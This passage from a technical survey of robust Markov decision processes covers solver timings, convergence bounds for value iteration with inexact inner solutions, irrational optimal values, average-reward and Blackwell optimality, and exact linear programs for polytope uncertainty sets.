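| Likelihood ellipsoid | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^2\log\lvert S\rvert$ |
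| Weighted Euclidean | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^3$ |

Bisection requires a budget that is a sum over actions. If two actions depend on the same regression parameters, the error in one partly determines the error in the other, so $D_a$ can no longer be computed separately for each action. Ho and colleagues exclude ellipsoids that couple actions in this way, so these ellipsoids still require the conic program.

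### Cheap steps instead of full solutions

Grand-Clément and Kroer avoid solving the max-min problem at every backup. Early in value iteration $v$ is far from its limit, so an accurate backup is wasted effort. Their first-order method, which uses gradients but no matrix inversions, improves $\pi$ and the distributions a little at a time while $v$ is still changing. In round $\ell$ it does the following for each state:

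1. The agent shifts its action probabilities a short step towards the actions that do best against nature's current distributions, and projects the result back onto $\Delta_A$.
2. Nature shifts its distributions a short step in the direction that hurts the agent, and projects them back onto $\mathcal P(s)$. It measures this direction at $2\pi^{\text{new}}-\pi^{\text{old}}$, which anticipates the agent's next step.
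3. After $\ell^2$ such pairs of steps, the method averages the round's policies and distributions and uses the averages to compute the new value of the state.
4. The next round continues from the last policy and distributions.

The output is a weighted average of all the policies, with more weight on later ones. Looking ahead in step 2 improves the convergence rate for a fixed $v$ from $1/\sqrt T$ to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Nature's projection also separates by action once the multiplier of the shared ball constraint is fixed. A bisection finds that multiplier, and each trial value requires $|A|$ projections onto the simplex.

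If the number of steps per round grows faster, the total running time approaches the order of $|A|^2|S|^3\log|S|\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$. Value iteration with an interior-point method takes $|A|^{3.5}|S|^{4.5}\log^2(1/\epsilon)$. The first-order method therefore saves a factor of about $|A|^{1.5}|S|^{1.5}$, but its running time has a factor of $1/\epsilon$ where the interior-point method's has a logarithm. With 100 states and 100 actions, the saving is a factor of a million, but an accuracy of $10^{-6}$ cancels nearly all of it.

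Their experiments used a much looser accuracy of 0.1 and ran on a laptop. For value iteration, Gurobi 8.1.1 solved each program starting from the previous solution. On random problems with a discount factor of 0.8, the two approaches took similar times at small sizes, and the first-order method was faster from about 50 states and 50 actions. It was also faster on a machine-replacement problem, and about ten times faster on a model of drug dosing with three actions. However, the dosing result is weak evidence about ellipsoids, because the stated radius $\sqrt{|S||A|}$, taken literally, is so large that the ball contains every possible list of distributions and does not restrict nature at all.

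### Timings since 2018

In 2018 Ho and colleagues timed the $L_1$ bisection against Gurobi 7.5 on the backup of a single state, in problems with 25 to 200 states and as many actions. The bisection was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster in most cases. At the largest size it was 1,500 times faster on inventory problems and 49,000 times faster on random ones. It was only about 10 times slower than an ordinary backup.

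The 2022 experiments covered the likelihood ellipsoid and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The times below are in milliseconds and must also be for one state, since MOSEK took about 50 milliseconds for just one projection with 1,000 successors.

| Set | States and actions | MOSEK 9.3 | Bisection | First-order, round 3 | First-order, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ellipsoid | 100 | 149 | 2.6 | | |
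| Likelihood ellipsoid | 200 | 687 | 11.8 | | |
| Likelihood ellipsoid | 300 | 1,909 | 25.8 | | |
| Kullback-Leibler | 100 | 3,383 | 22 | 176 | 490 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 200 | 46,049 | 84 | 705 | 1,955 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 300 | 215,871 | 176 | 1,542 | 4,283 |

The first-order method falls further behind in later rounds because it takes $\ell^2$ steps in round $\ell$, and its measured times grow exactly in proportion to $\ell^2$. Ho and colleagues did not run it on the ellipsoid because Grand-Clément and Kroer designed it for a different set, Euclidean balls. They also compared only single backups, not how long each method takes to reach a good policy.

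The latest measurements, from February 2026, show much smaller gains over commercial solvers. On random problems with up to 100 states, Ho and colleagues found their $L_1$ method 10 to 430 times faster than CPLEX, 10 to 280 times faster than Gurobi 13 and 40 to 250 times faster than MOSEK. For the Euclidean norm, the ranges were 10 to 260, 6 to 70 and 4 to 120. Their own method was up to 30 times faster than the 2018 algorithm on the largest problems, so a slower method does not explain the smaller gains. The solvers had a better formulation this time, because Ho and colleagues swapped the max and the min before calling them, which left each solver only a single level to minimise that bounds every action's value. The problems were also smaller than the largest of 2018, and each action could reach only 30 per cent of the states. A user who sets up the program well should probably expect a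 special method to be tens or hundreds of times faster at this size.

### Irrational values from rational data

When $\mathcal P(s)$ is a polytope and all the data are rational, each backup solves a linear program with rational coefficients, so it maps rational values to rational values. The limit of these backups can still be irrational. Zhong and Ye prove that an s-rectangular problem with rational data can have an irrational optimal value and a unique optimal policy that is also irrational.

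Three states are enough to show how this happens. Let the discount factor be $\gamma=\tfrac12$. A good state gives a reward of 1 in every period forever, so its value is 2, and a bad state gives no reward and has value 0. The third state has two actions, each with a reward of 1, and nature chooses a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The first action stays in the state with probability $p$, the second moves to the good state with probability $1-p$, and both otherwise lead to the bad state. Nature's choices form a line segment with rational endpoints, which is about the simplest possible polytope.

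Let $v$ be the value of the third state. Nature does best by making the two actions equally good, so $pv=2(1-p)$ and $p=2/(v+2)$. The backup then gives

$$v=1+\frac12\cdot\frac{2v}{v+2}=1+\frac{v}{v+2},$$

and multiplying out leaves $v^2=2$. Starting from zero, value iteration produces $1,\ \tfrac43,\ \tfrac75,\ \tfrac{24}{17},\ \tfrac{41}{29}$ and so on, which are all rational and converge to $\sqrt2$. The agent has to take the first action with probability exactly $2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$, and any other probability guarantees less.

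The square arises because nature's best compromise between the two actions depends on $v$, which depends in turn on that compromise. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can choose a vertex for each action separately, so it has no compromise to make. The agent can choose a single action, and the optimal value solves a linear system with rational coefficients. A linear program with rational data and an attained optimum has a rational optimal solution. Zhong and Ye therefore show that no rational affine formula can recover the optimal value or policy of every s-rectangular problem from the solution of such a program.

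## Convergence of value iteration with exact and approximate inner solutions

In the last example, value iteration approaches $\sqrt2$ but never reaches it. The same usually happens when the optimal values are rational, so stopping after finitely many backups leaves some error. The size of the error depends on the number of backups and on how accurately the solver handles each inner problem.

### One rate for every shape

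The distance between two value vectors is their largest absolute difference in any state, $\|u-v\|_\infty=\max_s|u(s)-v(s)|$. Two properties of the robust backup $T$ together determine how fast this distance shrinks.

The backup $T$ is monotone, meaning that if $u\le v$ in every state, then $Tu\le Tv$. Because a distribution $p$ has no negative entries, $u\le v$ implies $p^{\top}u\le p^{\top}v$. Taking the minimum over a set of distributions, multiplying by $\gamma$, adding the reward and taking the maximum over actions all preserve this order.

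Adding a constant $c$ to every value raises the backup by $\gamma c$. The entries of $p$ sum to one, so $p^{\top}(v+c\mathbf 1)=p^{\top}v+c$ for every $p$, and the minima and maxima move by the same amount.

Now let $d=\|u-v\|_\infty$. Then $u\le v+d\mathbf 1$, and the two properties give

$$Tu\;\le\;T(v+d\mathbf 1)\;=\;Tv+\gamma d\,\mathbf 1 .$$

Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the opposite inequality, so

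$$\|Tu-Tv\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|u-v\|_\infty .$$

A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below one. It has exactly one fixed point, here $v^{*}$, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to $v^{*}$.

The proof uses only that the members of the uncertainty set are probability distributions, so the contraction factor is $\gamma$ for polytopes, ellipsoids and finite sets of distributions. It is also $\gamma$ for sets that couple the actions of a state, where the agent maximises over mixtures of actions. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément proves the contraction for every compact set, without assuming convexity or rectangularity. Without rectangularity, the fixed point $v^{*}$ still exists but need not be the best worst-case value.

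### Counting backups

After $k$ backups from a starting vector $v^0$, the error is at most $\gamma^k\|v^{*}-v^0\|_\infty$. With rewards between 0 and 1, all optimal values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a start from zero, the initial error is therefore at most 10, and an error below 0.01 requires $0.9^k\le0.001$, or

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx 65.6 .$$

So 66 backups are enough, and some problems need all 66. With a single state and a reward of 1 in every period, the error after $k$ backups is exactly $10\cdot0.9^k$, which is 0.0106 at $k=65$ and 0.0096 at $k=66$. Uncertainty can't affect this error because the state has only one possible successor. The number of backups needed rises quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, to 917 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 11,508 at $\gamma=0.999$.

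Value iteration converges faster than this bound on many problems. In the earlier machine example, with $\gamma=0.99$, the error in the value of running the machine until it breaks shrinks by a factor of $\gamma q$ per backup, where $q$ is the probability that the machine keeps working. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 344 backups at the nominal $q=0.99$ and 171 at the worst case of 0.97, while the general bound guarantees this reduction only after 688. The robust problem converges faster than the nominal one here because nature's choice shortens the machine's life. Any uncertainty set with a worst case of 0.97 would give the same rate, whatever its shape.

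The optimal values are unknown, so a program needs a stopping rule that it can check. By the triangle inequality and the contraction,

$$\|v^{*}-v\|_\infty\;\le\;\|Tv^{*}-Tv\|_\infty+\|Tv-v\|_\infty\;\le\;\gamma\,\|v^{*}-v\|_\infty+\|Tv-v\|_\infty ,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\|v^{*}-v\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Tv-v\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

To guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$, the program can stop when a backup changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.001 in the example. Grand-Clément's notes bound the number of backups before this happens by a simple formula that replaces $\ln(1/\gamma)$ with the slightly smaller $1-\gamma$. The formula gives 70 backups here instead of 66.

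Accurate values do not by themselves guarantee an equally good policy. Suppose $v$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$, and let $\pi$ take the best action for $v$ in each state. Write $v^\pi$ for the worst-case value of $\pi$ and $T^\pi$ for the backup with its actions fixed, which is also a contraction. Since $T^\pi v=Tv$,

$$\|v^{*}-v^{\pi}\|_\infty\;\le\;\|Tv^{*}-Tv\|_\infty+\|T^{\pi}v-T^{\pi}v^{\pi}\|_\infty\;\le\;2\gamma\epsilon+\gamma\,\|v^{*}-v^{\pi}\|_\infty ,$$

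so the policy loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.18, eighteen times the error in the values. Bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes 93 backups.

If rewards are non-negative, starting from below with $v^0=0$ avoids the extra work. The first backup cannot lower any value, and by monotonicity no later one can either. The greedy policy $\pi$ for $v^k$ therefore satisfies $T^\pi v^k=v^{k+1}\ge v^k$. Applying $T^\pi$ repeatedly keeps the values at or above $v^{k+1}$, and they converge to $v^\pi$, so the policy's worst-case value is at least $v^{k+1}$. After 66 backups, the policy is also within 0.01 of the optimum.

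### Errors from the inner solver

The sorting methods for intervals, $L_1$ balls and likelihood ellipsoids solve the inner problem exactly, apart from rounding, while interior-point methods and bisection solve it only to within a tolerance. If the computed inner minimum is wrong by at most $\eta$ for every action, the backup is wrong by at most $\delta=\gamma\eta$, because the backup multiplies the inner minimum by $\gamma$ and taking the maximum over actions can't increase the largest error.

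Let $E_k$ be the error after $k$ such backups. Each one shrinks the old error by $\gamma$ and adds at most $\delta$:

$$E_{k+1}\le\gamma E_k+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k\;\le\;\gamma^kE_0+\delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})\;\le\;\gamma^kE_0+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The errors can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is tight, because for the single state with reward 1, a solver that always returns $\delta$ too much makes value iteration converge to $(1+\delta)/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

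At $\gamma=0.9$, a final error of 0.01 requires the error $\delta$ in each inner solution to be at most 0.001. At $\delta=0.001$, inner errors can account for the full 0.01, leaving no room for the error from stopping after finitely many backups. Splitting the 0.01 equally between the two sources gives $\delta=0.0005$ and requires 73 backups, compared with 66 when the inner solutions are exact.

The stopping rule needs the same correction. A program computes only the approximate backup, which may differ from $Tv$ by up to $\delta$, so the error of $v$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the observed change and $\delta$. If the threshold is much smaller than $\delta$, the program may also never stop. For example, if the solver's errors alternate between $+0.001$ and $-0.001$ in the single-state problem, the change per backup settles at $2\delta/(1+\gamma)\approx0.00105$ instead of shrinking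 to zero, so a program that starts from zero with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ never stops.

For an ellipsoid without special structure, an interior-point method takes on the order of $n^{3.5}\log(1/\delta)$ operations per inner problem. With $n=|S|$ successors, rewards between 0 and 1, and the error divided equally between the two causes, the total is of order

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}}_{\text{backups}}\;\times\;\underbrace{|S||A|}_{\text{inner problems}}\;\times\;\underbrace{|S|^{3.5}\ln\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}}_{\text{one solution}} .$$

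One logarithm comes from the number of backups and the other from the accuracy of each inner solution. This also explains the squared logarithm in Grand-Clément and Kroer's bound for ellipsoids that couple actions. With exact inner solutions, only the first logarithm appears. The second adds little work as the accuracy requirement tightens. At $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the final error from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raises the number of backups from 73 to 160 and the work per solution by a factor of 2.2, so the total work grows about fivefold.

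Early inner problems do not need the same accuracy as late ones. If backup $j$ has error $\delta_j$, with the count starting at zero, the error after $K$ backups is at most

$$\gamma^KE_0+\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{K-1-j}\delta_j .$$

With 73 backups and $\gamma=0.9$, the later backups multiply an error in the first one by $0.9^{72}\approx0.0005$. A solver can therefore start with a loose tolerance and tighten it geometrically. For an interior-point method this saves only about half the work, because $\log(1/\delta_j)$ rises steadily from a small number to its final size. It saves much more for a method that takes $1/\delta$ steps, since only the last few backups need many steps. Grand-Clément and Kroer's first-order method is of this second kind, and its short early rounds rely on this effect.

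### Which side the error falls on

The bounds so far are the same for errors of $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, but only an error of $+\delta$ can make a policy look safer than it is.

As with linear programs, stopping early with a feasible distribution overestimates the inner minimum. Suppose the solver for the machine example always stops at $q=0.985$, although nature may choose anything down to 0.97. Value iteration then values the running machine at $1/(1-0.99\cdot0.985)\approx40.2$, slightly above the sale price of 40, so the owner keeps it. The computed value is close to the true optimum of 40, but the policy's worst-case value is 25.2. No practical solver would stop early on a problem this small, but in a large problem the output would not reveal the mistake.

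A feasible dual point gives an underestimate instead. In the earlier case with $\hat p=(0.5,0.45,0.05)$, $v=(0,5,10)$ and a Euclidean radius of $\sqrt{0.02}$, the true minimum is about 1.92. The feasible distribution $(0.55,0.45,0)$ gives 2.25, and the dual point with all multipliers $\mu$ at zero gives 1.75. The true minimum lies between these values, so neither is off by more than 0.5. If a solver returns both kinds of point, the gap between their values can therefore serve as $\delta$, although the backup should use only the lower value.

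Numerical solvers may return multipliers that violate the dual constraints slightly. For ellipsoids and sets described by $Bp\le c$, every $\mu\ge0$ gives a valid bound, so it is enough to set any negative entries of $\mu$ to zero and recompute the bound. For polytopes with auxiliary variables, this may not be enough, because the multipliers must also satisfy $G^{\top}\mu=0$. When a shared budget couples the actions and the program bisects over the state's value, the lower limit of the final interval is the safe one, because nature cannot reduce the state's value that far.

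Lower bounds on the inner minima also lead to a guarantee for the policy, even though the solver's errors may vary from one backup to the next. For (s,a)-rectangular sets and non-negative rewards, start with $v=0$ and any policy, and in each round do the following:

1. For every state and action, compute $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\ell(s,a)$, where $\ell(s,a)$ is a dual lower bound on the inner minimum for the current $v$.
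2. In each state, take the action with the highest result. If this result exceeds the current value of the state, store it as the new value and store the action in the policy.
3. Otherwise, keep both the old value and the old action.

The stored values never exceed what the stored policy guarantees, because every round preserves $v\le T^\pi v$. This inequality holds at the start because rewards are non-negative. In a round, if a state changes, its new value is at most the exact backup of its new action for the old values; otherwise, the old inequality still applies. Stored values never decrease, so by monotonicity, replacing the old values with the new ones cannot lower the right-hand side. Repeated application of $T^\pi$ then gives $v\le v^\pi$.

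If each lower bound keeps the backup error at or below $\delta$, the distance to $v^{*}$ still satisfies $E_{k+1}\le\gamma E_k+\delta$. With $\delta=0.0005$ and $\gamma=0.9$, 73 rounds therefore give a policy within 0.01 of the optimum and a reported value that the policy is guaranteed to achieve. With two-sided errors of the same size, a greedy policy is only guaranteed to be within $(2\gamma\epsilon+2\delta)/(1-\gamma)=0.19$ of the optimum.

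### When the closed form leaves the simplex

The closed form for an ellipsoid still gives a lower bound when its minimiser has negative entries. But the contraction proof relies on non-negative entries, so repeated use of the formula may not converge.

In the case above, the formula's minimiser is $(0.6,0.45,-0.05)$, which gives a value of 1.75. Raising the third successor's value from 10 to 11 lowers the result to about 1.70, so the backup is not monotone. The true minimum stays at 1.92 because the worst-case distribution gives that successor zero probability.

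Without monotonicity, the change in an inner minimum is still at most the largest value of $|p^{\top}(u-v)|$ over the set, and

$$|p^{\top}(u-v)|\le\|p\|_1\,\|u-v\|_\infty .$$

The vector $(0.6,0.45,-0.05)$ has an $L_1$ norm of 1.1, whereas a probability distribution has a norm of 1. If no member of the enlarged sets has an $L_1$ norm above 1.1, the bound on the contraction factor rises from $\gamma$ to $1.1\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the new bound is 0.99, so value iteration still converges, but the number of backups needed to guarantee that they reduce the error a thousandfold rises from 66 to 688. At $\gamma=0.95$ the new bound is 1.045, which no longer guarantees convergence.

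A factor above one in a bound doesn't prove that value iteration diverges, but two states are enough to make it do so. A good state pays 1 in every period forever, with no uncertainty. A bad state pays nothing, moves to the good state with nominal probability 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. Let the Euclidean radius again be $\sqrt{0.02}$, which moves 0.1 of probability between two successors. The closed form gives the good state a probability of $-0.05$ and the bad state 1.05. The bad state's value then follows

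$$v_{\text{bad}}\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\,(1.05\,v_{\text{bad}}-0.05\,v_{\text{good}}) .$$

In the true worst case, nature keeps the system in the bad state and the value is 0. Starting from zero, the closed form gives the following results:

| Discount factor | Bound $1.1\gamma$ | Actual factor $1.05\gamma$ | Computed value of the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.945 | −8.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.045 | 0.9975 | −380 |
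| 0.99 | 1.089 | 1.0395 | falls without limit |

The rewards are all non-negative, so the negative values are artefacts of the formula. At $\gamma=0.95$ the iteration converges even though the bound exceeds one, but the result is unusable. At $\gamma=0.99$ the backup has no fixed point.

The computed values remain below the true ones, so the failure makes the agent too pessimistic rather than unsafe. The rule that keeps the larger of the old and new values also prevents the divergence. It leaves the bad state at 0, which happens to be its exact value. In general, it is better to check the signs of the minimiser's entries and call an exact method when one is negative.

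### Objectives without a discount factor

In verification, the objective is often the probability of reaching a target state or the total reward collected on the way there, both without discounting. With $\gamma=1$, the contraction proof shows only that a backup doesn't increase distances, so it no longer guarantees a unique fixed point or a convergence rate.

The fixed point may not be unique. For example, if a state's only action leads back to itself, its equation is $v=v$, which every number satisfies, although the probability of reaching a target elsewhere is zero. In the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen and colleagues therefore define the value as the least fixed point. Before iterating, they use the graph of possible transitions to identify states whose values need no computation, such as the targets. For total reward, they also assign an infinite value to every state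 from which some policy may fail to reach the target.

Without discounting, the usual rule of stopping when a backup changes the value by no more than a set tolerance also fails. Suppose a state leads to the target with probability 0.001, to permanent failure with probability 0.001, and otherwise back to itself. The probability of reaching the target is one half, but the first backup from zero changes the value by only 0.001, so a program with that tolerance stops and returns 0.001. With discounting, dividing the change by $1-\gamma$ would prevent this. Interval iteration, one of the remedies that Suilen and colleagues list, computes a second sequence that approaches the true value from above and stops when the two sequences are close. It also needs a graph analysis, because a loop can hold the upper sequence at a false fixed point.

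When transition probabilities are uncertain, the transition graph may be too. Suppose the system moves from its current state to the target with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. If nature may choose $x$ from $[0.001,0.1]$, the system reaches the target with probability one, in at most 1,000 steps on average. If the interval is $[0,0.1]$, nature can set $x=0$, and the system never reaches the target. An arbitrarily small change in the uncertainty set can change the worst-case probability of reaching the target from one to zero by letting nature delete an edge of the graph.

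If the graph is fixed, every transition is either possible under all of nature's choices or impossible under all of them. When the uncertainty set is also compact, the possible transitions have some smallest probability $p_{\min}>0$. If no policy can keep the system forever among the states whose values are still unknown, the system leaves them within $|S|$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^{|S|}$. Therefore $|S|$ backups multiply the distance between any two value functions by at most $1-p_{\min}^{|S|}$. This restores convergence from any starting point, but the bound is nearly useless as an estimate of the rate. With ten states and $p_{\min}=0.1$, for example, the factor is $1-10^{-10}$.

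Interval sets fix the transition graph when all possible transitions have positive lower limits. A Euclidean ball fixes it when the condition that makes its closed form exact holds strictly. Neither shape has an advantage, because fixing the graph depends on whether the set touches the boundary of the simplex.

### Average reward and discount factors near one

For systems that run indefinitely, a designer may prefer to maximise the long-run average reward per period. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every compact (s,a)-rectangular set, some policy without memory or randomness is optimal for the worst-case average. Depending on the shape of the set, however, there may be no worst choice of transition probabilities.

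Their example has a single action. At each step, the system leaves the starting state with probability $\alpha$. It moves to an absorbing state with reward $-1$ with probability $\beta$, and to an absorbing state with reward 0 with probability $\alpha-\beta$. The starting state also has reward 0, and nature may choose any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\beta\le\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha>0$, the system eventually leaves, and the average reward is $-\beta/\alpha$, which nature can lower to $-(1-\alpha)$. This bound approaches $-1$ as $\alpha$ approaches 0. But at $\alpha=0$ the system never leaves and the average reward is 0, so nature can approach $-1$ but not attain it.

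The permitted set is compact and convex, but its boundary is curved. An ellipse that touches an edge of the simplex only at the corner $\alpha=0$ can have the same effect. Polytopes avoid the problem because nature needs to consider only finitely many vertices, and Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a worst case then exists. Fixing the graph also removes the problem in this example. If $\alpha$ must be at least 0.01, nature chooses exactly 0.01 and the average is $-0.99$.

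Discounted problems with $\gamma$ close to 1 show the same contrast. In the curved example, the worst choice is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{1-\gamma}-(1-\gamma)}{\gamma},$$

which is about 0.091 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.0099 at $\gamma=0.9999$, and it never settles. For a fixed policy and a polytope, the same vertices remain a worst case once $\gamma$ is large enough.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold below one, so a designer who uses one doesn't have to choose an exact discount factor. Ordinary finite Markov decision processes always have such a policy, but Grand-Clément and colleagues construct a compact, convex, (s,a)-rectangular problem that doesn't. It has two actions whose uncertainty sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the worst cases move along these boundaries, and the better action keeps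 changing. Even then, one deterministic policy is nearly optimal in that, for any tolerance, its worst-case return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ stays within that tolerance of the best possible for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

The sets that designers use don't cause this problem. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a deterministic Blackwell optimal policy exists whenever an (s,a)-rectangular set is compact and definable, which roughly means that it can be described using polynomials, exponentials and the elimination of variables. Polytopes, ellipsoids, Kullback-Leibler balls and Wasserstein balls all qualify. The difference between two policies' values is then a definable function of $\gamma$, so it can change sign only finitely many times, and the ranking of the two policies stays the same for all $\gamma$ above the last change.

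These guarantees no longer hold when the uncertainty couples the actions, even if the polytope is just a line segment. In one example, the agent can guarantee an average of at least $1-\epsilon$ by taking a risky action with any small probability $\epsilon>0$, but never taking it guarantees only 0, so no policy attains the limit of 1. In another, the unique optimal policy for $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$ takes one action with probability $1-1/(2\gamma)$. This probability increases with the discount factor $\gamma$, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

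For definable (s,a)-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that repeating the backup with $\gamma=1$ and dividing the result by the number of backups converges to the optimal average. Raising the discount factor towards 1 at a suitable pace also converges to it. They have no convergence rate for either method, since neither has a fixed contraction factor below one. In principle, solving one discounted problem with a large enough $\gamma$ would also work. For polytopes there is a known bound on how large $\gamma$ must be, but they found it too close to 1 for practical use, even in very simple problems.

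Experiments measured the convergence rates on problems with 20 states, using both interval sets and Euclidean balls. In three of the four types of problem, the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ iterations. On a healthcare model, the two methods based on single backups were slower, at about $1/\sqrt t$. The results for balls should be treated with some caution because the experiments used the closed form, which may produce negative probabilities, and with $\gamma$ at or near 1 there is little or no discounting to offset them.

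## Exact solution when the set is a polytope

Value iteration approximates the optimal values to any tolerance, which is enough for many purposes, but some questions need the exact values. Suppose a contract requires a worst-case return of at least 40 and the true value is exactly 40. Upper and lower bounds can converge to 40 without ever showing whether the requirement is met. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, add that value iteration controls only the absolute error. Relative error can be harder to control, and in some related games a good relative approximation is enough to recover the exact value.

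The tolerance needed to find the best action also depends on how many digits the data have. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose one action leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every period forever, so the action is worth $0.9\cdot10=9$. A second action gives an immediate reward of $9-10^{-d}$ and ends the process. Value iteration from zero ranks the second action higher until the number of backups $k$ is large enough that $9\cdot0.9^k<10^{-d}$. This takes about 240 backups for $d=10$, and every further digit adds about 22. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this dependence because its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

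### A finite game with rational values

With (s,a)-rectangular polytopes, nature only needs to choose among vertices, so it has finitely many choices for each state and action. The robust problem is then a turn-based game on a finite graph. The agent picks an action, nature picks a vertex of that action's polytope, and that vertex gives the distribution of the next state. Conversely, Zhong and Ye turn any finite game of this kind into a robust Markov decision process by giving each of the minimising player's states a single action, whose uncertainty set consists of all weighted averages of that player's moves.

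If the data are rational, the vertices are rational too, and so are the optimal values $v^{*}=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$, where the rows of $P$ are the worst-case vertices for an optimal policy and $r$ is the vector of rewards.

In principle, this allows value iteration to find the exact answer by rounding. Two different fractions with denominators of at most $D$ differ by at least $1/D^2$, so once the error is below $1/(2D^2)$, only the correct fraction is within that distance of the estimate. But even with 20 states, rewards of 0 or 1, interval limits given to two decimals and $\gamma=0.99$, the determinant of the linear system allows denominators of up to about $10^{86}$. Rounding safely would then take about 40,000 backups in arithmetic with more than 170 digits. It makes more sense to find the optimal policy and nature's vertices directly, then solve the linear system once.

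### One linear program for a fixed policy

Suppose the policy $\pi$ is fixed and only nature has choices to make. The worst-case value $v^{\pi}$ satisfies

$$v(s)\;\le\;r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ and every }p\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(s)).$$

The inequalities mean that $v\le T^{\pi}v$, where $T^{\pi}$ is the robust backup with its actions fixed by $\pi$. Because $T^{\pi}$ is monotone, no vector that satisfies them exceeds $v^{\pi}$ in any state. Maximising $\sum_s v(s)$ under these constraints therefore gives $v^{\pi}$ exactly.

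The difficulty is that each state has infinitely many constraints, one for every distribution in its polytope. Listing only the vertices would make the number finite but possibly exponential. Suilen and Pérez instead use a standard step from robust optimisation. All the constraints of one state hold together exactly when $v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\min_p\gamma\,p^{\top}v$, and linear programming duality replaces the minimum by a maximum over multipliers. A number is at most a maximum exactly when some choice of multipliers reaches it, so the multipliers can join $v$ as variables of one program. For sets of the form $Bp\le c$ within the simplex, the result is

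$$\begin{aligned}\max_{v,\;\mu\ge0,\;\nu}\;\;&\sum_s v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\nu_s-c_s^{\top}\mu_s &&\text{for all }s,\\ &\nu_s\le\gamma\,v(i)+(B_s^{\top}\mu_s)_i &&\text{for all }s,i.\end{aligned}$$

The variables $v$ and $\mu$ never multiply each other, so this is an ordinary linear program. With 100 states and interval sets, 200 inequalities define each state's set, and the program has about 20,000 variables and 10,000 constraints, not counting the sign conditions.

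A single uncertain state shows how it works. Let $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and let the state pay 0.2 in each period. Nature chooses the probability $\lambda\in[0,1]$ of staying. Otherwise the system moves with equal chances to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0, so leaving is worth 1 on average. The constraints are

$$v\le0.2+\tfrac12\big(\lambda v+1-\lambda\big)\qquad\text{for all }\lambda\in[0,1].$$

The bound is $v\le0.7$ at $\lambda=0$, $v\le0.6$ at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and $v\le0.4$ at $\lambda=1$. The linear program returns exactly 0.4. Value iteration from zero gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4 without reaching it.

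Since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, a policy can serve as a short proof that the robust value reaches a given threshold, and the proof can be checked by evaluating the policy. The threshold question is therefore in NP, as Suilen and Pérez show. A short proof that the robust value is below the threshold consists of one vertex for every state and action. These vertices define an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time, and if its optimal value is below the threshold, so is the robust value. The question is therefore also in coNP, which makes it very unlikely to be NP-hard.

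Neither argument carries over to polytopes that couple the actions of a state. Optimal policies may then need irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions, as in the example with value $\sqrt2$. For these sets, Suilen and Pérez show only that the threshold question is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Why the same step fails for the optimal policy

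Ordinary Markov decision processes also have a linear program for their optimal values, but with the inequalities reversed. It minimises $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,p_{s,a}^{\top}v$ for every state and action. Maximising over actions gives lower bounds on $v(s)$, and minimising over distributions gives upper bounds. Either set of bounds is linear by itself, but the robust optimum involves both.

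The lower limits require $v(s)$ to be at least a minimum, so they hold if a single distribution $p$ satisfies $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\top}v$. Both $p$ and $v$ are then variables, which makes the product $p^{\top}v$ nonlinear. For example, suppose nature chooses between an outcome worth 1 and one worth $y/2$, where $y$ is the value of another state. The constraint $x\ge\min(1,y/2)$ allows the points $(x,y)=(0,0)$ and $(1,4)$, but not their midpoint $(0.5,2)$. The permitted region isn't convex, so no system of linear inequalities in $x$ and $y$ can describe it.

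The upper limits define a region that is not convex, because they require $v(s)$ to be at most the worst case of some action, and the agent chooses which. If the agent can choose between those same two outcomes, the constraint is $x\le\max(1,y/2)$, which allows $(1,0)$ and $(2,4)$ but not their midpoint $(1.5,2)$. Duality still gives a polyhedron for each deterministic policy, so the permitted region is a union of these polyhedra. Zhong and Ye note that an exact linear program could include a separate evaluation for each policy, but with 10 actions in each of 100 states there are $10^{100}$ policies.

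### Robust policy iteration

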